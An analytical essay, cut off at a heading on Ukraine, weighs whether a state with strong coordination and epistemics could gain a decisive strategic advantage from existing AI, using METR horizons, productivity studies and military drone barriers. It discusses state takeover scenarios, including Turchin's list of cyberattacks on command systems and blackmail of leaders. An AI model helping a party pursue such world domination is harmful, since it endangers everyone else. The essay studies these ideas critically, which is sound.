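# Whether a well-coordinated state with strong epistemics could gain a decisive strategic advantage from existing AI

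## The claim, its terms and its four premises

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that whoever holds it could take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and writers on AI have mostly used it for machines that nobody has built yet. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the usual view the "dominance doctrine". Its proponents expect that whoever builds superintelligence first, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every domain, will gain overwhelming power over everyone else.

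Some people argue that AI systems already in service can do far more than any government gets out of them. They blame slow, divided and badly informed institutions, and say that a state that fixed its institutions could pull ahead of every rival without waiting for a better model. Hardly anyone has set out this case in full. Most of the relevant writing is about future AI, so judging the claim depends a good deal on what its terms mean and which arguments also apply to existing systems.

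### How large the advantage has to be

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a "level of technological and other advantages" great enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). The inclusion of non-technological advantages matters here because rivals can buy or copy a lot of existing AI. A state that beats them with it will probably do so through something they lack, such as an arsenal, a store of data or a better-run administration.

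Kokotajlo stresses that the term describes an ability. Its holder might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck. The lead required also changes over time. Pablo notes in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Nuclear weapons are the obvious reason a larger lead is needed today.

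A useful edge makes a state better at some task but leaves its rivals able to resist, so it falls short of a decisive strategic advantage. Alexey Turchin's paper *Narrow AI Nanny*, from about 2018, gives the example of the bombe, the electromechanical machine that Alan Turing designed to test guesses about the German Enigma cipher. Turchin credits it with giving the Allies informational domination over the Axis, but the Allies still had years of fighting ahead.

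Winning one war does not by itself give a state a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo reports that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who doubted that a company could gain such an advantage, agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually "win a war handily". But the winner would still face the other powers, which would probably be more alarmed and better armed than before. It would have a decisive advantage only if it could beat them too, even if they fought together.

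Leadership among the great powers is also different from the ability to dominate the world. The United States clearly led between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs, but whether it could have dominated is disputed and can't be tested. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's chapter run by KatjaGrace (2014), one member suggested that the Americans could have done so by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replenishing their small stock of weapons. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a great deal of territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would more likely have sent its army across the rest of Europe.

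Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, uses the term "major strategic advantage" for some of the range in between. Turchin borrows the term and says that a decisive strategic advantage is overwhelmingly stronger and requires superintelligence. If the definition included that requirement, the claim about existing AI would be false whatever the evidence showed. Bostrom's definition doesn't include it, so the question remains open.

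### What counts as existing AI

The power a government could gain from existing AI is the power it could gain if no laboratory anywhere trained a model better than the best one now in service. Everything else could still change. The government could rewrite its procedures around the models it has, connect them to its databases and sensors, write software that lets them operate other tools, retrain its officials, and buy more chips to run more copies.

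The freeze applies only to AI, so other technology can still advance. If engineers use a current model to design a cheaper drone, any resulting advantage counts as coming from existing AI. Fine-tuning, in which engineers train a finished model further on their own data, is harder to classify. A model that has learned a ministry's forms and vocabulary is still the same model, used more effectively. If the training enabled it to plan campaigns that no earlier system could plan, it would be more natural to call it a new model.

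The claim does not cover a state that sets thousands of copies of today's best model to work on AI research, has a much stronger model a year later, and uses that model to overwhelm its rivals. Existing AI started the process, but the state won with a system that did not exist at the start, and it would have won nothing if the research had failed.

Excluding this route makes the claim much harder to defend, because the dominance doctrine depends on it. As Amadori and colleagues describe the reasoning, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress compounds, and even a small lead grows until no competitor can close it. The leader then uses its systems to develop weapons, including ones that could disable a rival's means of retaliation. Under the freeze, progress can't compound this way, so a state can gain a lead only by making better use of tools that others also have.

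The claim also assumes that rivals' AI stops improving, which makes it easier to defend. In practice, other states' models will keep improving, so a government that spent five years perfecting its use of a 2026 model might then face a rival with a worse bureaucracy but a much better model.

### Coordination and institutional epistemics

Coordination is a state's ability to make its ministries, armed forces and firms act on one plan and change how they work. Institutional epistemics is how well an organisation forms accurate beliefs, passes them to the people who make decisions, and corrects its errors. A state can have one without the other.

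A state can coordinate very well and still act on false information. Suppose its general staff decides to route all targeting through an AI system, and by the end of the year every brigade has complied and the arms factories have retooled to match. The system mistakes decoys for missile launchers. Two analysts noticed this in March, but their commander had staked his promotion on the programme and withheld their memo, so the state is about to bomb a large number of decoys.

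A republic, on the other hand, might have the best forecasting office in the world. The office publishes its hit rate, and ministers read its reports and believe them. Its analysts conclude, correctly, that AI-guided drones have made the country's tanks a waste of money. But the army refuses to give up the tanks, the province that builds them votes against closing the plant, and the treasury and the defence ministry each wait for the other to pay for the drones. Six years later the army still has its tanks, even though everyone agrees that the forecast was right.

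Good judgement also helps a state tell whether it has a decisive advantage, a problem Turchin discusses as "knowability". A state could have such an advantage and not realise it, because its rivals keep their own strength vague. He cites Soviet hints in 1947 that the nuclear secret was no longer secret, which left the extent of Soviet progress uncertain. He says a state would first need surveillance good enough to know what all its opponents can do. Overestimating its lead would be a worse mistake, because a government that acts on it may, as Turchin warns, start a world war.

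### The four premises

The argument from existing AI to a decisive strategic advantage has four premises:

1. Existing AI has large unused capability, a gap that writers on AI call a capability overhang.
2. Institutions are the main obstacle to using it.
3. One state could remove that obstacle before its rivals do.
4. The resulting advantage would be decisive.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If governments already get most of what existing AI can offer, even a perfectly run state will have little more to gain. If the real obstacle is a shortage of chips, or models too unreliable for serious work, reform will make the government more orderly but achieve little else. If several states reform at about the same pace, they will all grow stronger and the balance between them will stay roughly the same. And a state that gets years ahead of all others may still face a rival able to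 destroy its cities.

Modest doubts about each premise therefore add up. Someone who thought each premise 70% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance that all four hold at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. At 90% each, the chance is about 66%. These numbers are illustrative and cover only this route to a decisive strategic advantage. A state with ordinary institutions and vastly more chips than any other might conceivably also gain one with existing AI, but its success would support a different argument.

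The premises are also in some tension with each other. If institutions waste most of what AI offers because institutional change is slow and painful everywhere, it will also be slow and painful for the state that is supposed to change quickly. If change is easy once somebody has shown how, rivals will copy it. The argument works only if one state can reform while the others fail to for years, and a defender ought to be able to say which state that would be and why.

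### Earlier statements of the idea

The closest thing to a direct statement of the claim is a reader's comment on Kokotajlo's (2019) online essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Writing about future AI, Kokotajlo argued by analogy with history that a modest technological lead could become decisive even without a sudden leap in AI. He partly withdrew the argument two years later. The reader suggested a different path, combining rather mediocre AI with some real-world capability that few possess.

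The reader's toy example is a program like AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself, that picks targets and works out the other details of a nuclear war plan. Many companies could build it, but only a country with a large arsenal could benefit from it, and the reader counted three: the United States, Russia and China. If the program gave a country an advantage of 1,000 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, the first of the three to have it would hold a temporary decisive strategic advantage. Other capabilities might play the same role as the arsenal, such as mass surveillance, very large stores of data, idle computing power and drone factories.

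Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated D points above their opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). A gap of 1,000 points gives about 0.997, so the stronger chess player would win nearly every game. The analogy to nuclear war is weak because players earn their ratings over many games, and there is no record of nuclear wars from which to compute a rating. An Elo score also reflects only who won, while a government would want to know how many of its own cities would survive.

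The reader conceded that the first country to get the program would be unlikely to risk a first strike, and added that each of the three countries has internal problems that would get in the way of such a project. This is already a worry about coordination. Another participant observed that leaders might start the war merely because they believed in the program, even if it didn't work. Poor institutional epistemics could therefore lead a state to attack when it had no real advantage.

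Turchin makes the longer case. He wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, which he thinks nobody knows how to make safe, and he works out how a hypothetical rational actor would do so. In his scenario, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the American National Security Agency (NSA) or an arm of the Chinese government, would use narrow AI (systems good at a limited class of tasks) to gain a decisive advantage, take over the world, and then run a global "AI police" to stop unauthorised AI research. Turchin describes this as "not what we recommend" and says there is nothing good about the plan.

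He chooses an intelligence service because it already has money, sensors, pools of data, experienced researchers and access to other secret programmes. It can also read everyone else's published research without sharing its own. His list of ways to win includes finding all of an enemy's nuclear weapons and the codes to disable them, planting malicious software in its command systems, blackmailing its leaders, and manufacturing missiles and drones far more cheaply. He doubts that any single method would be enough, so a state would probably have to combine several, with the "strategic coordination of all these projects into one workable system". Even then, he expects the advantage to last no more than a year.

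This is close to the claim about existing AI but gives it limited support, because Turchin lists possibilities with little evidence that any would work. Several depend on things that a freeze would rule out or that did not exist when he wrote, such as self-replicating nanotechnology and a world model good enough to play geopolitics like a board game, which he thinks unlikely without general AI. He places most of his scenarios in Sotala's lesser category. In the claim's favor, current general-purpose models can do a much wider range of tasks than the systems he had in mind, and Bostrom's definition sets no minimum duration, so a year might be enough for a state that recognized its advantage.

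*Narrow AI Nanny* assumes that a secret agency would always outperform public knowledge, which readers of the forum version questioned. A commenter who had worked in cryptography estimated that the NSA was 20 to 30 years ahead of public research in that field. When Turchin asked whether the same held for AI, the commenter saw no reason to think so, since the agency was still mainly recruiting pure mathematicians and not the engineers who build AI. This is one outsider's impression from years ago, but it is a reason not to assume that a state good at one secret technology will be good at another.

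Nobody has settled how capable AI would have to be to give a state a decisive strategic advantage. Barnett and Scher (2025) list the level of intelligence required among some 400 questions for further work in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They also treat turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge, even for a United States that leads the world with far stronger systems than today's.

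### Doubts about the concept itself

Many experts do not expect AI to give anyone such an advantage. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "replacement doctrine". Its adherents expect AI to take over much human work, but deny that it will produce military technology that would let one actor prevail over all the others.

Some sceptics go further and doubt that decisive strategic advantage is a helpful idea. They are usually arguing against the scenario in which an AI with its own goals seizes the world. They point out that wealth among people, revenue among firms and power among nations all roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few hold a great deal but anyone rarely holds more than about 80% of the total. They also argue that conquest is usually unwise, because war destroys resources and can go wrong, while a strong party can grow very rich through trade and law. On their view,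 a strong party also gains less from removing its neighbours as a threat the weaker those neighbours are.

The sceptics' point about distribution applies to states almost unchanged, because nations are one of their own examples. Opponents reply that the answer depends on which comparison is chosen, because power is distributed very differently among biological species. Nations seem the better comparison for a contest between states that already have armies and diplomats. That comparison makes domination improbable at the outset but doesn't show that it is impossible.

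The point about bad bargains concerns whether a state would use a decisive strategic advantage, not whether it has one. A state that could conquer the world but preferred to trade with it would still have the advantage under Bostrom's definition. Its neighbours would have less to fear, but only while that preference lasted, and critics of the argument note that parties with hard power have often taken what they wanted.

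The sceptics also expect the ability to coordinate to improve gradually, so that others see power concentrating and have time to respond. They are discussing AI systems, but the same reasoning applies at least as well to governments. A state that reorganised itself around AI would have to merge ministries, move budgets and retire generals, and foreign embassies would notice these changes.

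## How much of existing AI goes unused

To measure a capability overhang, a researcher needs to know how much users get from AI and the most they could get. The second figure is hard to obtain. For example, no tax office uses today's models perfectly, so nobody knows how much a tax office could do if it did.

Researchers therefore estimate unused capability indirectly. Some compare a product's ordinary users with its heaviest users, whose use they treat as a rough guide to what is possible. Others ask firms how much value they expected from AI and how much they got. A few track how much people produce after they start using AI. These measures of output matter most for the argument about states, because a government gains nothing from use alone. So far, though, they cover little besides software.

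### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT users

OpenAI published two definitions of the capability overhang in January 2026. Its study *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Its essay *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them. A clerk who runs every email through a chatbot but saves no time has closed the first gap without narrowing the second. The study's data are mostly about the first.

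Its main measure is the number of reasoning tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a reasoning model writes as working notes before it answers. Harder questions usually need more notes, so OpenAI treats the count as a sign of how deeply someone uses the model. To make the comparison fair, OpenAI counted only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay about $20 a month and all have the same access to reasoning models.

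The user at the 95th percentile used 7 times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost 3 times as many per message. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times the usage of the typical subscriber, even without counting the coding tools that its engineers mainly use. Across more than 70 countries, users in the leading countries used 3 times as many tokens as users in the lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. Among paying users of the company version, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning, which are among the more advanced features.

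People clearly use the same product very unequally, but the lighter users may not be missing much. A retired teacher who asks for recipes and a physicist who asks for proofs could both be getting everything they want. Token use is also an unreliable measure of benefit, because a model that makes no progress for ten minutes still uses many tokens, and a muddled question can use more than a clear one. OpenAI concedes that its measure is an imperfect proxy that doesn't capture what the tools could do at their best. Its evidence on results is thin, consisting of a few users' stories and a survey of 9,000 workers in which people who used more advanced features also reported saving more time.

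OpenAI itself raises another problem with the ranking of countries. Twenty dollars is a much larger share of income in Pakistan than in the Netherlands, so Pakistani subscribers are probably people with a serious use for the product. Their average is weak evidence about Pakistan as a whole, and even weaker evidence about its ministries or army.

OpenAI also sells the product whose use it is measuring. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who runs its programme of partnerships with governments, presented the study alongside new offers from that programme in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026). He warned that lagging countries might fall behind "in ways that will be difficult to reverse". The counts may well be accurate, and OpenAI thinks they understate the gap because they leave out its most advanced subscribers and most software built on its models. But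 the inference from unequal use to lost value is doubtful, and testing it requires looking at what heavy users produce.

### What heavier use produces

Software is the best place to look for unused AI capacity, because programmers leave a dated record of nearly everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double output within twelve months, and the company let its engineers use the tools without limit. Output was measured in pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and merge into the product.

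The company hit the target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Other things had also changed at the company, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after taking up AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%, but this is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two alternative methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%. Both results are statistically weak, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

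Developers produced about 1.5 times their earlier output three months after they started using AI, and about twice their earlier output after nine months. The growth may reflect an overhang, in which people needed most of a year to learn what their tools could do, but three new models also came out during those months, and the study could not separate their effect from that of practice. With AI frozen at its present level, a state would get only the part that came from practice.

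Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on tokens for the main coding tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. If ChatGPT subscribers followed the same curve, someone who used 7 times as many tokens would get about 1.4 times as much done. The comparison is crude because the kinds of work are very different, but it suggests that a ratio of tokens can greatly overstate the difference in work done.

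The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68% as the company gave more of the reviewing to AI. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but nobody measured the value of the extra code. Output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from no effect. A government with forty-year-old pension software would probably see a gain closer to the lower figure.

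Writing more code also doesn't produce proportionally more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Adopting the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. The supply of new apps grew in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not.

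Demirer and colleagues think that human work is the bottleneck. Someone still has to review the code, decide whether it is any good and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. For a single stage of work in which the two matter equally, the corresponding formula is

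Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is what AI contributes, H is human effort and Y is the result. If X and H both start at 1, then Y is 1. Doubling X raises Y by 21%, and an unlimited amount of X raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, and the full model chains several stages together, but any version with this elasticity hits a ceiling unless people speed up too or AI takes over their part of the work.

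Not all of this applies to governments. The study leaves out software that organisations write for their own use, which is most of what a ministry would write. A ministry also doesn't need to attract customers in an app store, but it needs people who can tell whether a program works, and it may have fewer of them than a software company.

More recent figures show activity still climbing. *The Customer Is the Builder* (October 2026) reports that GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts in a single quarter, compared with an average of 5.9 million in 2023 and 2024. It also counts about 1.1 million public files named AGENTS.md, which hold instructions for coding agents. According to the paper, these figures don't establish how much usable software was produced or whether coding agents caused the increase.

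For the first premise, the software studies suggest a gain of perhaps 50% at a firm with willing staff and unlimited tools. He and his colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case and its results closer to an upper bound than an average. A 50% gain would transform many government departments, but it is far short of 7 or 15 times.

### What firms report

Outside software, the evidence comes mostly from surveys. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the consultancy McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Eight in ten said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, compared with 39% the year before, as IT Brief UK reported. Over the same year, the share of AI-using organisations that had moved past trials and pilots to wider deployment rose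 from 38% to 44%.

The share of firms that credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its impact significant also stayed at about 6%. This suggests that the flat share reporting any effect on profit doesn't hide much growth at firms that already had one. But profit can miss some of AI's benefits. If every firm in an industry saves money with the same tool, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, and their profits won't rise. A state that got cheaper shells or faster paperwork would keep the benefit.

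Newer surveys compare what companies got from AI with what they expected or wanted. *AI Business Value Capture Sits at 38%, Bain Finds* (Blake, 2026) reports October research by the consultancy Bain, in which 951 companies had realised 38% of the value they expected from AI. ITPro's *'Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point'* covers a Gartner survey in which only 3% of organisations had achieved the cost savings they wanted. The missing 62% in Bain's figure may not be unused capability. The companies may have expected too much, perhaps because of vendors' claims, in which case 38% may be close to all the value they could have got.

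OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, attributes the shortfall to users. In a post quoted in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (Estrada, 2026), she called deployment "a change-management challenge, not a belief gap". The argument that a well-coordinated state could gain a decisive advantage from existing AI depends on this explanation, but the shortfall could instead come from models that don't work well enough.

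### Unreliable models as the rival explanation

Suppose a customs office tries a model on cargo manifests and the model gets nine in ten right. The staff can't tell which ones it got wrong, so they still read every manifest themselves. The office may be using the model about as much as it should, even though it looks to a visitor like a backward office leaving an expensive tool unused.

The best-known data on reliability come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task can be, in a skilled human's working time, before a model's chance of completing it falls to a given level. At the 50% horizon the model succeeds half the time, and at the 80% horizon four times in five. METR gives models over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. The chance of success on a task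 of length t is roughly

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

When METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its tracker in February 2026, the model's 50% horizon was about 14 and a half hours and its 80% horizon was 1 hour and 3 minutes. A manager who accepted a 50% success rate could therefore hand over nearly two days' work, while one who needed 80% could hand over only about an hour's. The following month, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would bring Opus 4.6's 50% horizon down to about 12 hours, still more than ten times its 80% horizon.

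Governments often need success rates far above 80%. Extending the same curve to 99% would give a task length of about ten seconds, but that probably reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's ability. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Even the 50% horizons are imprecise. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729. Models newer than Opus 4.6 have reached the limits of the test, and METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

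The tasks are also tidier than most work. Each has clear instructions, and a computer can score most of them. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR's completion times for humans are those of a newcomer to the job, who would take longer than someone who already knew the office and its files.

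Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 95% per step, the probability falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The two models would look almost equally good in a demonstration of any one step. To complete the whole task 99% of the time, a model would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

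This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and never repaired, so it often underestimates how likely a model is to finish a long task. If Opus 4.6 did a 12-hour task as twelve separate one-hour tasks, with an 80% chance of success at each, it would finish only about 7% of the time. By METR's estimates, the real figure is around half. The model presumably fixes many of its own mistakes along the way. Some of its failures may also have little to do with length, as when a short task needs a trick it doesn't know.

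### How much a better user could recover

Poor reliability doesn't rule out an overhang, because a skilled user can get good work out of an unreliable model. The size of the overhang depends on how much good work such a user can get and what resources it takes.

Checking the model's work helps most. Suppose someone checks each step taken by the earlier model, which is right 95% of the time per step, and has it retry once whenever they catch a mistake. If the checker catches half the mistakes, the chance of finishing all 20 steps correctly rises from 36% to about 59%. It rises to about 79% if they catch four in five, and to 95% if they catch them all. A model that looked useless for the job becomes quite good at it, provided the checker knows the subject. That may be why experienced people seem to get more from AI. ITPro's *Enterprises are facing a “capability paradox” with AI skills* reports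 a PA Consulting survey in which 70% of senior leaders said that AI let them do things they couldn't have done before, against 38% of junior staff. Both groups were judging their own work, though, and senior leaders may simply rate theirs more highly.

Retrying failed tasks helps less than one might expect. If a model had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time. METR tested GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it got the mixed ones right half the time, three attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 63%, and no number of attempts would raise it much past 67%. The user would also have to recognise which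 attempt had succeeded.

Splitting a job into pieces works well when the pieces are independent. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and much government work is similar. If a ministry has a million benefit claims, the model can take them one at a time and handle each as reliably as any other short task. METR chose its own long tasks because they are harder to split. When an engineer debugs a complex system, each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones. A user can still divide such work into stages, but the main benefit is that someone can check the work at each stage.

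So a good user might raise the chance of success from one in three to better than three in four on work that someone can check step by step, and gain very little on tasks where the model always fails. There seems to be no measurement of this for a whole government. Much depends on how easily answers can be checked, which varies enormously from one kind of state work to another. A cyber unit that wants a way into a rival's network can run every attack the model suggests on its own copy of the software and keep the 5 in 100 that work. An intelligence office that asks what the rival's president will do next spring can't test the answer until then.

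## Whether coordination is the main obstacle

The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Michael Horowitz base their theories of national power on the difference between having a technology and being organised to use it, Ding for whole economies and Horowitz for armed forces. Their work gives some historical support to the second premise, that institutions are the main obstacle to using existing AI. It gives less support to the third, that one state could remove this obstacle before its rivals do.

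### Why some states adopt faster

Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which almost every industry can eventually use. The older leading-sector theory holds that a country rises by dominating a few new industries and profiting from being first. Ding thinks how widely a technology spreads matters more. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz's (2024) review of Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the book's central claim is that broad adoption across many sectors drives long-run growth and determines which nations become the most powerful.

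Around 1900, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding credits machine tools, which spread through American factories of every kind, and the schools that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to use them. By the same reasoning, a state that wanted more from existing AI would need many officials and technicians who could use it in their work, and would gain much less from a few more brilliant researchers.

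In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argued that the United States is better than China at diffusing key technologies, so he does not expect an authoritarian state to reorganise fastest. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* also presents his view that China does much worse at diffusion than most accounts suggest. His theory covers growth over decades, though. Engineering schools take years to produce engineers, and a rival that sees them working can open its own. A country that slowly becomes the richest may still be far from able to dominate the others.

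In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, examines which armed forces adopt new ways of fighting. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the book, he argues that a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the ability to change how it recruits, trains and operates.

Innovations differ in how much money and organisational change they require. Aircraft carriers take enormous sums and years of practice, so few navies have operated them well. A lot of existing AI is cheap by military standards. If Horowitz is right, the ability to reorganise around it should largely determine who benefits, and a poor army that adapts easily might overtake a rich one that doesn't.

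A useful theory has to identify flexible organisations before they adopt something new, because anyone can call an army flexible afterwards. When Horowitz applied his theory to terrorist groups that took up suicide bombing, he used a group's age to judge its flexibility. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, critics replied that size was a better guide. If large organisations are more rigid, that counts against the third premise, because any state strong enough to consider dominating the world will have a very large military.

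There is also an economic reason to expect poor coordination to hold AI back. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) point out that firms and military branches invest too little in technologies whose benefits mostly go to others. For instance, a navy that labels all its sensor data pays the full cost, but the army and air force share the benefits. Someone in charge of all three branches has more reason to fund the work. But Ding and Dafoe add that such an investment matters strategically only to the extent that its benefits stay inside the country. If the navy's methods leak, rival countries benefit too.

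### The arithmetic of reorganising

Suppose a defence ministry takes 100 days to approve and field a new piece of equipment, and its officials spend 30 of those days writing and checking documents. A model that does the paperwork ten times as fast cuts those 30 days to 3. The whole process still takes 73 days, because the other 70 haven't changed.

In general, if AI speeds up a share p of a process by a factor s, the whole process speeds up by

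1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With p = 0.3 and s = 10, the gain is 1.37. A model that did the paperwork instantly would raise the gain only to 1.43. But if the ministry reorganised so that AI could take on 80% of the work, the original model would give a gain of 3.6, and the process would take 28 days. Reorganising would therefore help the unreformed ministry far more than a better model would.

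Reform can also remove steps altogether. Suppose that files spend 50 of the 100 days waiting for signatures that nobody needs. The ministry can halve the total by dropping the signatures, which it could have done in 1995 without any AI. If it then gives the paperwork to the model, the remaining 50 days fall to 23. Reform alone makes the process twice as fast and AI alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, but together they make it 4.3 times as fast, so each clearly makes the other more effective.

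The argument's weakness is that p can't always reach 0.8. Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 days are spent building a prototype and flying it until something breaks. Reorganisation can't turn this physical work into work AI can do, so AI could take over at most 60% of the process. The gain would be 2.2 with the same model and 2.5 with a perfect one. The second premise therefore depends on how much of the remaining delay comes from institutions and how much from factories, batteries and test flights.

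### Eight barriers to military drones

Jake Steckler, a researcher at the think tank GovAI and a former US Army aviation officer, examines these delays in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). His case study is autonomous drones, which can navigate and carry out complex operations without human control. He identifies eight barriers, drawing on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities. He illustrates each barrier with examples but doesn't measure how much delay it causes.

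Steckler considers which barriers a total war with a rival such as China would ease, but he does not sort them by what it would take to remove them. Most are still fairly easy to classify as institutional, technical or physical.

| Barrier | Kind | Example | Effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Technical | The best object-detection models that run on small devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
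| Cultural inertia | Institutional | In 2016 the general who ran the Army's aviation centre warned that too many drones would take away from crewed aircraft | Gives way once the consequences become real |
| Bureaucratic processes | Institutional | Two offices managed the purchase of one armed drone, one for the aircraft and one for the munition | Speeds up |
| Political obstacles | Institutional | Congressional committees have repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an ageing surveillance drone | Among the first to fall |
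| Industrial challenges | Physical | American drone makers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | Output rises, but some components remain unavailable |
| Testing and evaluation | Physical, partly institutional | The Navy's Fire Scout helicopter drone first flew in 2013 but got clearance for operations only in 2019 | Speeds up, but a minimum standard remains |
| Integration complexities | Institutional, partly physical | In 2024 a warship captain facing Houthi attacks put off an AI software update, unsure about using it in combat | Remains difficult, however urgent |
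| Oversight constraints | Institutional | Pilots recall waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Some procedures speed up, but humans still approve the use of force |

Five of the eight barriers are wholly or mostly institutional, but this count is misleading as support for the second premise because one barrier can be enough to stop a project. An army can't deploy a drone that nobody knows how to build, however keen it is to have one. Steckler says engineers must solve the technical problems before the other barriers matter.

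The technical barrier is harder to remove if AI stays at its present level. Steckler expects large drones, such as the uncrewed jets that will accompany fighters, to soon carry enough sensors and computing power for capable autonomy. Small, expendable drones still need big improvements in models, batteries and chips. A state limited to existing AI could wait for better batteries and chips, but not for better models.

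The institutional failures are still striking. The Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Two officials involved told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it used money from the Army, Navy and Air Force, which insisted on using their existing contracts.

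Putting one office in charge doesn't reliably fix this. A single office has run the F-35 fighter programme for three services since 2001, and the programme has still had over a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth. The Army spent more than ten years pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones that couldn't keep up with them. Everyone followed the plan, and Steckler's squadron won an award partly for its commitment to it. The Army had coordinated well enough, but bad news wasn't reaching the people who could have stopped the programme.

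American procurement can also be quick. In summer 2025 SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for a cheap attack drone reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The firm's small size, the simple design and an existing programme for buying new technology quickly probably helped.

The physical barriers would remain even after a very good reform. One manufacturer says drones cost 100 times as much to build in the United States, because the government restricts Chinese components in its weapons. Congress could repeal that restriction, but the country would then depend on its main rival for parts in a war against that rival. American workers also earn roughly ten times as much as comparable Ukrainian ones, and better coordination between ministries won't quickly close that gap.

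Drones are an unusually hard case, as Steckler acknowledges. Software for analysing intelligence or planning supplies doesn't need a factory, and testing it costs less. Unreliable models, wary officers and shortages of computing power still slow its adoption. But physical constraints cause less of the delay, so the second premise is more plausible for an intelligence office than for a drone fleet.

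Steckler concludes that what the US military builds, tests and trains with before a war will matter far more than what it can improvise during one. This poses a difficulty for the third premise. A major war may be the surest way to get a government to reform, but it pushes the enemy to reform too.

### Reform in Ukraine
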